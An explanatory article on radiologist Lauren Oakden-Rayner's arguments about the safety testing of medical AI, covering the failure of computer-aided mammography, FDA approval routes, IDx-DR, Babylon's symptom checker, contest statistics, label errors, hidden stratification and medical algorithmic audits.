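# Lauren Oakden-Rayner on the safety testing of medical AI: "Medical AI safety: we have a problem" and the later posts

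## Before 2018: how medical AI was tested, and the failure of computer-aided mammography

Lauren Oakden-Rayner is an Australian radiologist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher in Adelaide. In July 2018 she published a blog post, "Medical AI safety: we have a problem", in which she argued that regulators were letting AI systems into clinics on accuracy tests alone, without evidence of how the systems affect patients. She also builds medical AI. The project behind her doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), produced a hip-fracture detector and a model that predicts five-year mortality from a chest scan.

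Oakden-Rayner's argument relies on a precedent from radiology, her own specialty, which the blogger treszkai (2018) highlighted in a summary of the post. From the late 1990s, American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for the radiologist to check. CAD did well in tests before use, but the largest studies of daily practice then found no benefit. Understanding how that could happen requires knowing how developers test diagnostic models and what regulators ask of them.

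### Testing a diagnostic model

Developers usually start with stored cases. They collect scans from past patients and fix a reference answer for each, from a biopsy result, say, or from the agreement of several specialists. Then they run the model and compare its output with the reference answers. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the disease:

| | Ill (50) | Healthy (950) | Total |
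|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Model clears | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, here 855 out of 950, which is also 90%. Most models give each patient a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the model flags the patient. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

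A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each made up of one ill and one healthy patient, in which the ill patient has the higher score. With 50 ill patients and 950 healthy ones, there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. If the ill patient has the higher score in 45,125 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Random scores would give about 0.5.

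None of these measures reflects how rare a disease is. In the table, roughly one in three flagged patients is ill. But screening mammography finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women. If 5 in 1,000 women had cancer, the model, with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, would flag four or five women with cancer and about a hundred without it.

A retrospective accuracy study tests a model on stored cases and does not affect anyone's care. In a reader study, doctors read the same cases with and without the model, or their readings are compared with the model's. In a prospective accuracy study, researchers run the model on new patients as they arrive and wait to learn who was ill. This removes the temptation to pick convenient cases, but the study still measures only how often the readings are correct. In a randomised trial with patient outcomes, researchers randomly assign patients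 to care with or without the system and compare what happens to the two groups, such as how many die or have a cancer found late. Oakden-Rayner points out that such a trial leaves little or no room for an "implementation gap", the difference between a system's performance in tests before use and in practice, because the trial measures the effect of using it. She also grants that trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky.

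### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a medical device. The legal scholar Robert J. Kim describes the system in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026). A 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Low-risk devices need only general controls, such as those on manufacturing. Medium-risk devices must also meet controls specific to their category, and the highest-risk devices need full clinical testing before sale.

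Manufacturers can bring a device to market by three main routes. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For software that reads images, the evidence is typically a retrospective accuracy study or a reader study. De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on sale. The manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical performance data, and later products can then claim substantial equivalence to it. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk devices and normally requires clinical studies of safety and effectiveness.

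By Kim's count, 96% of the more than 1,200 AI devices that the FDA has let onto the market came through 510(k), leaving about fifty for De Novo and premarket approval together. Kim objects that similarity between devices is a poor guide to how AI will behave. Two catheters of similar shape will probably behave alike, but two neural networks with the same architecture may have learned entirely different things.

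The first mammography CAD product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, received premarket approval in 1998 rather than 510(k) clearance, so the 510(k) route alone does not explain what happened with CAD. The promising studies behind ImageChecker had run the software on test sets of mammograms.

### CAD in the laboratory and in the clinic

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) give the most thorough account of the episode in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They write that the early studies favouring CAD were laboratory work, in which researchers selected mammograms and measured how often the software marked the cancer. Software can score highly on that test and still be of very little use in a clinic. The most optimistic estimate was that CAD raised the sensitivity of screening by 20%. Radiologists working without it find four or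 five cancers in every 1,000 women, so with it they would find about one more. To find that extra cancer, they would have to act on the correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 marks that the software had put on harmless spots.

Some early researchers tested CAD in clinics. One source of the 20% figure is a prospective study of 12,860 patients at a community breast centre, in which the radiologist recorded a reading without CAD, then looked at the software's marks and immediately recorded a second reading. This design may slightly favour the software, because a radiologist who knows the marks are coming might look less carefully the first time.

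CAD spread because insurers paid for it. In 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By then Congress had required Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare raised the fee in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Medicare paid about $7 an examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year.

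The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice appeared in April 2007. A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found that CAD made diagnosis less accurate. According to a summary by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the main reason was the extra false positives. The team had linked mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries, so that it could also count cancers that surfaced within a year of a clear result. Seven facilities installed CAD during the study, so the team could compare the same places before and after. Lehman and colleagues later ran a similar but larger study, comparing readings made with and without CAD by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

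| | Fenton's team (2007) | Lehman and colleagues (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of screening | 1998–2002 | 2003–2009 |
| Women | 222,135 | 323,973 |
| Mammograms (with CAD) | 429,345 (31,186) | 625,625 (495,818) |
| Sensitivity, without → with CAD | 80.4% → 84.0% (not significant) | 87.3% → 85.3% (not significant) |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.6% (not significant) |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 → 13.2 | 9.1 → 8.7 (not significant) |
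| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 → 17.6 | not an outcome of the study |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 (not significant) | 4.1 → 4.1 |

(In the 2007 column, the rates compare the seven facilities before and after they installed CAD.)

In the 2007 data, biopsies rose by a fifth while the number of cancers found barely changed. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer detected, clinics would recall 157 more women and perform 15 more biopsies. The additional cancer might well be a ductal carcinoma in situ, which is still confined to the milk ducts. These made up 28% of the cancers found before CAD and 37% afterwards. They are generally less aggressive than invasive cancers, so finding more of them may do little to prevent deaths.

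CAD also had defenders. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that the software made a single reader more sensitive with only slightly more recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. When Fenton's team published a second critical study in 2011, specialists quoted in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* replied that its data came from film mammograms and that newer software made fewer false marks.

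These were fair objections in 2011, and the 2015 study largely answered them. Lehman and colleagues used only digital mammograms. They also repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year on CAD, in case people needed time to learn it, and the results did not change. The large increase in recalls had gone, but there was still no gain. Their 95% confidence interval for the effect on cancers found runs from about 16% fewer to 15% more, which excludes the hoped-for 20% increase.

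Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues found this worrying but urged caution because the result came from a subgroup.

Neither study was randomized. The seven facilities in the 2007 study had chosen to buy CAD, all from the same company, and only 156 women screened with it there had cancer, so the true sensitivity with CAD could be anywhere from 77% to 89%. Fenton's team estimated that measuring sensitivity properly would take about 750,000 mammograms. In the 2015 study, radiologists may have used CAD for the harder cases, and non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the readings with CAD but 49% of those without. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for ethnicity, age and time since the last mammogram. They could not adjust for a radiologist's experience, so they compared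 the 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to the same radiologists' readings without it. Neither study measured deaths. The data best support the claim that CAD failed to deliver the promised gain in ordinary American use, though that seems too modest a claim for its critics. CAD may also have caused radiologists to miss cancers, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

A randomised trial also tested CAD, with rather good results. For *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram, to test whether one reader with CAD could match two without. AuntMinnie reported that one reader with CAD could. But most American practices could not afford a second reader, and the trial did not test whether CAD helps a radiologist who would otherwise read alone. It also counted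 cancers found, not deaths. Randomised trials of modern AI in mammography came only in the 2020s.

In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton urged Congress to end the payments. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

### Why the test results did not carry over

In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Jared Dunnmon name the laboratory effect and automation bias as possible causes of such gaps.

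The laboratory effect is the difference between how doctors read scans in an experiment and in daily practice. The name comes from *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), an experiment in which nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with unfamiliar ones. The set contained more cancers than normal screening would. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. If that holds generally, reader studies underestimate how well unaided doctors perform, which makes any software that helps or competes with them look better than it should.

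This may not hold generally. In *Screening Mammography* (2013), Soh, Lee and colleagues had ten readers from an Australian screening programme each reread up to 200 examinations that they had reported before. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between clinic and test was between 0.69 and 0.73. Other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77, so the test setting reduced agreement only slightly. Where performance changed, it was better in the test. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of cases, since each set was meant to contain as many cancers the reader had missed as cancers the reader had found, which left much room for improvement on a second reading. Soh and colleagues also note that in earlier comparisons the clinic readers sometimes had extra images, or CAD itself, which the laboratory readers lacked. Doctors do read somewhat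 differently in experiments, but it is unsettled whether they read better or worse, and neither experiment measured whether CAD helps less in the clinic than in the laboratory.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less carefully oneself. Challen, Denny and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) that the effect seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Radiologists using CAD could take an unmarked mammogram as that kind of advice. The most direct evidence is a large 2006 reader study cited by Lehman and colleagues. Radiologists in that study were significantly less likely to call a visible lesion without calcium deposits abnormal when the software failed to mark it. The lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists is also consistent with automation bias.

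However, another large reader study, from 2014, found that CAD marks had no overall influence on radiologists. Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks after seeing thousands of false ones, which would explain the flat averages of the 2015 study without automation bias. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, attribute the 2015 result to how physicians interacted with CAD. That is plausible, but Lehman and colleagues had records only of which readings involved CAD, not of what the radiologists did with the marks.

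## July 2018: the warning and the comparison with drug regulation

"Medical AI safety: we have a problem" appeared three years after the largest CAD study, as a new generation of AI products began to reach patients. According to treszkai's summary, Oakden-Rayner's central claim was that AI systems could for the first time be responsible for medical disasters.

The argument starts by ranking medical AI systems by risk. Systems that only process information for a doctor carry the least. Next come triage systems, which decide the order in which patients are seen, then systems that make a diagnosis on their own, and finally systems that make predictions on their own. Treszkai writes in a summary that risk rises with complexity, but how easily a person can catch a mistake also changes from one level to the next. If a triage system puts a scan in the wrong place in the queue, a doctor still reads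 it, only later. A diagnosis issued without a doctor reaches the patient unchecked. No doctor can check a prediction of death within five years by looking at the scan again. The ranking is rough, because a triage system that sends a brain haemorrhage to the back of the queue could kill someone, and a prediction that nobody acts on does no harm.

CAD belongs near the bottom of this ladder because a radiologist read every mammogram, yet its good test results were not repeated in clinical use. Oakden-Rayner made the strongest case against CAD, that it led to more recalls, found no more cancers and caused some to be missed, although no single study had found all of this. She complained that regulators had seen this happen and were now allowing systems higher up the ladder onto the market on similar evidence. With two products in mind, she wrote that the FDA, Britain's National Health Service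 (NHS) and agencies elsewhere did not seem concerned about the specific risks of AI that makes decisions by itself.

### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas and upload the pictures. The software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

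Oakden-Rayner acknowledged in IDx-DR's favour that about half of people with diabetes do not have regular eye checks, and that a wrong referral decision rarely threatens anyone's sight immediately. But approving such a system "without clinical testing" worried her.

There had in fact been a trial, though its full results came out in a journal only at the end of August, a month after the post. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. The camera operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of each patient's retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's answers.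 For the 819 patients with usable results from both sides, the counts were:

| | More than mild disease (198) | Mild or none (621) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flags | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR clears | 25 | 556 | 581 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. IDx paid for the trial, and Michael Abràmoff is a director, shareholder and employee of the company. But an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

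Pearse Keane, an eye specialist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, were less comfortable with the numbers. The targets discussed with the FDA were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Keane and Topol (2018) note in *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* that the confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes values below the target. Forty patients had no usable grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is above the 75% the trial formally had to rule out but below the 85% target.

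An almost identical version of the system had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the ten-point drop and attribute it partly to a stricter reference standard, since the wide photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software analysed. They also say that enrolling patients in advance makes it harder to select cases that favour the system. The drop is good evidence for Oakden-Rayner's view that laboratory results make a system look better than it is, and the trial is also evidence that the FDA had asked for more than such results.

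The system had been tried on new patients in real clinics, so "without clinical testing" is right only in the sense that nobody had tested what the system does for them. The trial was observational, and its main outcomes were sensitivity and specificity. Keane and Topol, who also bring up CAD, say it is still unknown whether patients end up with good eyesight, or at least no worse eyesight, when clinics use IDx-DR. Finding out would require a study that intervenes in care, though they add that a randomised trial may not be feasible or warranted in every case.

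Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, argue that the trial did measure the software against patient outcomes, because the Wisconsin centre used a grading scale that predicts how the disease will develop. Abràmoff is a co-author of this paper too. A correct grade gives some indication of a patient's future sight, but not of whether the patient will go to the specialist or be treated in time.

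Wolf and colleagues went on to test part of that chain in a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21. All 81 in the AI group completed an eye exam, against 18 of 82 in the group referred to a specialist in the usual way. This large gain is unsurprising, because the AI group had the exam on the spot at their diabetes clinic. The follow-up rates, 64% in the AI group and 22% in the control group, are harder to interpret because the first is a share of the 25 patients whom the software had flagged and the second is a share of the whole control group. Sixteen people in the AI group saw a specialist, all of them flagged by the software. Eighteen in the control group did, and none of them turned out to have the disease. If the software's flags were mostly right, the specialists' time in the AI group went to people who needed it. The trial did not measure eyesight. Another randomised trial of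 the same product, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, studied clinic productivity. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review.

### Babylon's symptom checker

The second product was a smartphone triage service that the NHS was already using, which ran on AI from the London company Babylon. Users typed in their symptoms, and the service advised them whether to seek care. The post called it "definitely capable of leading to serious harm" because it recommends whether to go to hospital. Treszkai relays an example in which the system gave 90% confidence to a harmless diagnosis and did not list a lethal one that 90% of the doctors commenting on Twitter had suggested.

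In June 2018, according to Urology News, Babylon presented data that it said showed its chatbot outperforming the average doctor. Part of that evidence was a score on questions like those in the qualifying exam for British general practitioners. In an exam question, a doctor has already picked out and worded the relevant facts, which a frightened person with a phone cannot be expected to do. Such a score is weaker evidence than a retrospective accuracy study of the type described earlier, let alone the IDx-DR trial.

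In February 2020, Babylon responded to its most persistent critic, the cancer doctor David Watkins. It said that he had run some 2,400 tests and that its clinicians had found genuine errors in 20 of them, which it had fixed. These figures don't give an error rate for patients, because Watkins was looking for failures and did not sample ordinary users. Babylon collapsed in 2023, and its British business went to another company, eMed. The collapse was financial and doesn't show whether the chatbot was safe.

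### What drug regulation had learned

In the post, Oakden-Rayner asked whether medicine was racing towards an AI event on the scale of the elixir sulfanilamide or thalidomide disasters, both of which changed American drug law.

In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. The company had not tested the solvent for safety, and no law required it to. The syrup killed over 100 people, many of them children (Noema, *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*). In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

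Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and many women took it for morning sickness. Around 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs and other defects. Treszkai mistakenly credits the FDA with banning the drug early. The agency had never approved it, because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data. The scandal abroad still led Congress to amend the law in 1962, so that manufacturers also had to show, in well-controlled studies, that a drug works.

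Today a new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. A small trial in people then tests safety and dose, a larger one checks for signs of benefit in patients, and the last and largest trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or existing treatment. Most drugs that look good in the laboratory fail at one of these stages. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that bodies don't behave like computer models, so a promising molecule may miss its target, work only in a narrow group of patients or have a dangerous side effect.

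By this comparison, medical AI was going on sale after only the laboratory stage of testing. Oakden-Rayner also uses the language of drug testing in her thesis. She calls accuracy studies "pre-clinical", drug developers' term for work done before anyone has taken the drug, and describes the ideal test of an AI system as a randomised trial "much like a pharmaceutical trial".

Laboratory testing of a drug leaves out the patient's body, however, while laboratory testing of software that advises a doctor largely leaves out the doctor. Oakden-Rayner took this up in a follow-up post on the laboratory effect and automation bias, which Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon later refer to. These effects make a doctor's presence on the lower rungs of the ladder of risk less of a safeguard than it looks. An autonomous system avoids both effects at the moment of diagnosis, but nobody is there to catch its errors.

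The two drug disasters fit the argument less well than the laws that followed them do. Elixir sulfanilamide and thalidomide caused striking injuries that doctors could trace to one product. When a radiologist using AI misses a cancer, it looks like any other missed cancer. Researchers needed the records of hundreds of thousands of women to establish that CAD wasn't helping. If modern AI does harm in the same way, there may never be an event comparable to thalidomide. But that strengthens the case for trials, since doctors would not notice the harm in ordinary practice. CAD would have failed the 1962 requirement that a product work, rather than the 1938 requirement that it not be toxic.

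### Objections to the comparison

A drug stays the same molecule for decades, but a developer can change software every month, so clinics may be using a different version by the time trial results come out. Defenders of CAD made this point in 2011. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that manufacturers file a plan in advance, listing which parts of the device will change and how they will make the changes safely. Even so, regulators can find it hard to predict a device's risk over its lifetime, according to *Affirmative action* in Medical Device Developments. In that article, Johan Ordish of the British regulator, the MHRA, explains that systems that keep learning can be extremely sensitive to changes in their training data.

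This objection was weaker than it sounds for the products of 2018. Keane and Topol call it a common misconception that such systems keep learning while in use. IDx-DR had stopped learning before its trial began, and from then on it behaved like any other diagnostic software. If a small update can greatly change a system's behaviour, that is a reason to test it again, not to skip the first test. A practical problem remains, because nobody can run a trial lasting several years for every update. Somebody has to decide which updates are large enough to need one.

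A second difficulty is that medical AI ranges from software that tidies up an image to software that sends people home. Oakden-Rayner does not ask for drug trials for all of it, which would be absurd. Her ladder already separates these cases, and she and Dunnmon later wrote that "risk-critical systems in particular" need randomised trials. The disagreement is about which systems are risk-critical. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR under De Novo, and so as a device of low to moderate risk, but on Oakden-Rayner's ladder a system that diagnoses alone is one step from the top. According to her thesis, the FDA lets low- and medium-risk AI go on sale without randomised trials as long as the manufacturer monitors it afterwards, and no system classed as high-risk had yet come up for review. If the FDA rarely puts AI in its highest class, it will rarely ask for the strongest evidence, however strict its rules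 for that class are.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), the philosophers Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote raise a more technical problem. A drug trial can keep both doctor and patient from knowing who received the placebo, but a doctor usually knows whether a computer is helping. They write that doctors may work harder because they feel in competition with the machine, or relax and let it do the work. The doctors' experience also affects the results. In one study of skin cancer diagnosis, junior dermatologists gained a lot from AI advice, while senior ones gained little and did worse in cases where they had been confident at first but changed their minds because of the AI. A trial with six doctors, which is a typical number, could easily put most of the senior ones in the same group.

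One Chinese team had tried to hide the AI from doctors performing colonoscopies. A senior colleague watched a second screen and pointed out the software's alerts with a laser. In the control group, the alerts came from a sham system that marked bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. Genin and Grote think this made matters worse by exaggerating the benefit of the AI, because it compares doctors who have help with doctors who are being deliberately distracted. They would rather have a person in another room produce the alerts, or give every doctor the AI but vary how much it helps. To deal with differences in experience, they suggest assigning patients to doctors first and then randomising each pairing, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI. They also want trials to run for longer than a few weeks, until the novelty has worn off.

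It is also unclear what such a trial should measure. A drug acts on the patient directly, but a diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, and the doctor may ignore it. Researchers therefore tend to count correct diagnoses. Genin and Grote warn that this can hide overtreatment. The colonoscopy system, for example, found more small polyps, whose importance for preventing cancer is debatable. The extra cancers in the 2007 CAD data raised the same doubt.

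Genin and Grote still call trials necessary, though not sufficient, and most of their proposals would make trials longer and more careful. Their worries about doctors' behaviour apply least to the autonomous systems that worried Oakden-Rayner most, because those systems have no doctor at the point of diagnosis to compete with them or rely on them. Wolf and colleagues could run their trial of IDx-DR with fewer than 200 patients, but a trial that measured eyesight would need many more and a long follow-up, because retinopathy takes years to blind anyone.

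Some critics think drug trials measure too little. *Policies designed for drugs won't work for AI*, a 2019 column reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, argues that regulators should look beyond individual patients to health systems and communities, where the worst effects may fall on people with the least say. That is a reason to collect evidence besides trial results, but it doesn't support approving products on accuracy alone.

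Oakden-Rayner herself came to accept the objection about cost. In her thesis, she still calls clinical testing an urgent need, but she also says that nobody can plausibly expect it on the scale required, given how many systems are already in use or on the way. With Dunnmon, she wrote that no regulator was seriously considering drug-style trials before approval, and that "there is no path from here to there". They thought regulators might not even consider such trials until after a medical AI tragedy, much as the United States passed its drug laws in response to tragedies. In the thesis, she therefore asks a more modest question: if many systems will reach patients without a trial, how much of the danger can better testing reveal beforehand?

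## 2019 to 2022: better tests and audits as a stopgap for trials

By October 2019 Oakden-Rayner was looking for safety checks that regulators could adopt without rewriting their rules. She and Dunnmon called better testing before sale, together with monitoring afterwards, a "stopgap". Her work over the next three years dealt with problems that ordinary accuracy studies miss, and most of her remedies need a doctor's time rather than new technology.

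### Competitions and luck

Competitions are a common way to compare models. The organisers publish labelled scans for training, hold back others as a test set and rank the teams by their scores on it. Each team can usually submit only one or two models, so nobody can win by submitting hundreds and keeping the one that scores best by luck.

In *AI competitions don’t produce useful models* (September 2019), Oakden-Rayner argued that luck still affects the results. She asks the reader to flip a coin ten times and call it magic if it gives eight or more heads. The probability of this with a fair coin is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 5.5%, so one person who sees it might be impressed. But if 100 people do this with fair coins, five or six of them should get eight or more heads, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%, even though each person ran only one test. Similarly, a contest among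 100 equally good models will have a winner by luck. Being better is only a limited advantage, since a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time gets eight or more heads only 17% of the time.

Her main example is a contest in which 351 teams marked pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung, on chest X-rays. The top two scores differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. She estimated that it would take 920,000 cases to show that such a gap was not due to chance, but the contest's dataset had 3,200. After she corrected for some 500 submitted models, the number rose to 2.6 million. Only the models in 192nd place and below were reliably worse than the winner.

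When the post spread beyond her usual readers, she added a note that its statistics were wrong, though "wrong in the right direction", and only meant to illustrate the idea. One problem is that she seems to have calculated as if the two models were tested on different patients' X-rays. They were tested on the same ones and probably did worse on the same ones, so much of the chance variation cancels out when they are compared case by case. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs a tenth as many cases. Even at 0.99, it would need about 9,200, nearly three times as many as the contest had.

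Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied contests on the platform Kaggle and found little overfitting: models' scores mostly held up on fresh data. This is evidence against the title of her post. A contest's results may not show which of the top ten models is best, but all ten could still work well. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, defend contests mainly because organisers have learned to stop leakage, where a model has already seen the test material. Leakage is a different danger from the one she described, and a contest without it can still have too few cases.

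### Wrong labels

More cases don't help if the reference answers are wrong. For a paper that is now part of her thesis, Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 X-rays for each label in ChestXray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Software had produced the labels by searching radiologists' written reports for keywords, and the documentation listed an expected accuracy above 90%. Judging generously, she agreed with 60% of the pneumonia labels and 14% of the emphysema labels. Most of the images labeled "emphysema" showed air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) rather than the lung disease.

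A model trained on such labels learns the mistakes, and then does well on a test set that contains the same mistakes. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the images alone and at reduced quality, so her percentages are rough. But the error for emphysema was so large that detecting it didn't require fine judgement.

### Hidden stratification

A correct label can also cover very different patients. "Lung cancer" includes solid and partly solid tumours, which look different and have different outcomes. Hidden stratification, a term borrowed from genetics, means that a label contains such subgroups but nobody has marked them. A model's average score can then hide its failure on one of them.

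Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a doctor and a model that each find 95% of cancers, when 5% of cancers are an aggressive type for which any delay is dangerous. With 1,000 cancers, the results might look like this:

| | Slow-growing (950) | Aggressive (50) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Model finds | 930 | 20 | 950 |

Both have a sensitivity of 95%, but the model misses 30 of the 50 cancers that matter most. Doctors spend a lot of their training on rare, dangerous variants and suspect them on slight evidence. A model trained on the single label "cancer" sees few examples of the aggressive type, and its training doesn't penalize missing one more than missing any other cancer.

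Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for this effect in three medical models. For a later version of the paper they added an experiment with everyday photographs, where they could control the subgroups. They trained a model on 20 broad categories, such as marine mammals, each made up of five narrower ones that the training labels left out. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training photos, accuracy on marine mammals fell by 4 points and accuracy on dolphins by 14. The medical results were:

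| Task and measure | Whole test set | A subgroup that did better | A subgroup that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 98.1% | Moderately displaced fractures, 100% | Subtle fractures, 90.0% |
| Abnormal limb X-ray, AUC | 0.91 | Implanted metal, 0.98 | Worn joints, 0.76 |
| Pneumothorax, AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain, 0.94 | Without a chest drain, 0.77 |

The limb result is probably harmless, because worn joints are rarely urgent. The pneumothorax result is more worrying, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The model, a copy of a well-known research system, had apparently learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease. It did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

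Label errors may explain some of that drop. In her earlier review, Oakden-Rayner agreed with only 60% of the pneumothorax labels on images without a drain, although that figure probably comes from about ten images. If many of the patients labelled as having an untreated pneumothorax did not have one, the model's low scores for them were correct, and its true AUC on untreated cases would be higher than 0.77.

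She found the drain problem by looking through the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The team also tried to automate the search by having software group the images according to how the model represented them internally. This worked quite well for pneumothorax, with drains in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few. It barely separated the subgroups on the limb X-rays.

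### Which subgroups to test

There are far too many subgroups to label and test each one. A well-known skin cancer study from 2017 had over 2,000 diagnostic categories in its data and still left out features such as ink marks on the skin. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon therefore propose that professional bodies list the subgroups for each medical task once. Doctors would mark the subgroups where a mistake is dangerous, and those where a model is likely to do badly because the cases are rare, subtle or poorly labelled. Regulators would then ask for separate results only on subgroups with both marks. For example, the maker of a pneumothorax detector would have to report how well it works on patients without chest drains, and the maker of a fracture detector how well it works on subtle fractures.

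This would take little work if the test set already contained enough of the right cases, because the developer would only need to label them. But test sets often contain too few, and developers would have to collect more of the rare cases. The hip-fracture test, for example, had 643 fractures but only 38 subtle ones, so the true sensitivity for those could be from about 76% to 96%. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon also admit that no list will include every subgroup, and that testing on stored images does not measure the laboratory effect or automation bias, so CAD could have passed such a test and still failed in the clinic.

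Parts of the proposal have become ordinary advice. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to identify subsets by medical characteristics, demographics and scanner, and calls subset results an important requirement for FDA approval. Such testing needs records of who belongs to which subset. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories developers have recorded, and proposes a method, CAPRA, for finding subgroups when those records are missing or incomplete.

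Subgroups also overlap, which makes simple comparisons misleading. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify small regions of mammograms. The models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed findings, though density did affect false alarms. Distortion can be hard to see, so the result fits the prediction that models do worse on subtle findings. A developer who compared only age groups and ethnic groups would have missed this weakness.

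### The medical algorithmic audit

Testing a list of subgroups catches only the problems somebody has thought of. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, describes a way to look for problems nobody has anticipated. The method adapts a framework for auditing AI inside companies, and both the developer and the hospital can use it. Auditors look for the worst mistake a system can make rather than measuring its average performance.

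The auditors begin by writing down what the system is for and how it should help patients. Next they trace a patient's route through the clinic and list what could go wrong at each point. They score each risk by how severe the harm would be, how often it might happen and how likely staff are to notice in time. The combined score is only for ranking the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark.

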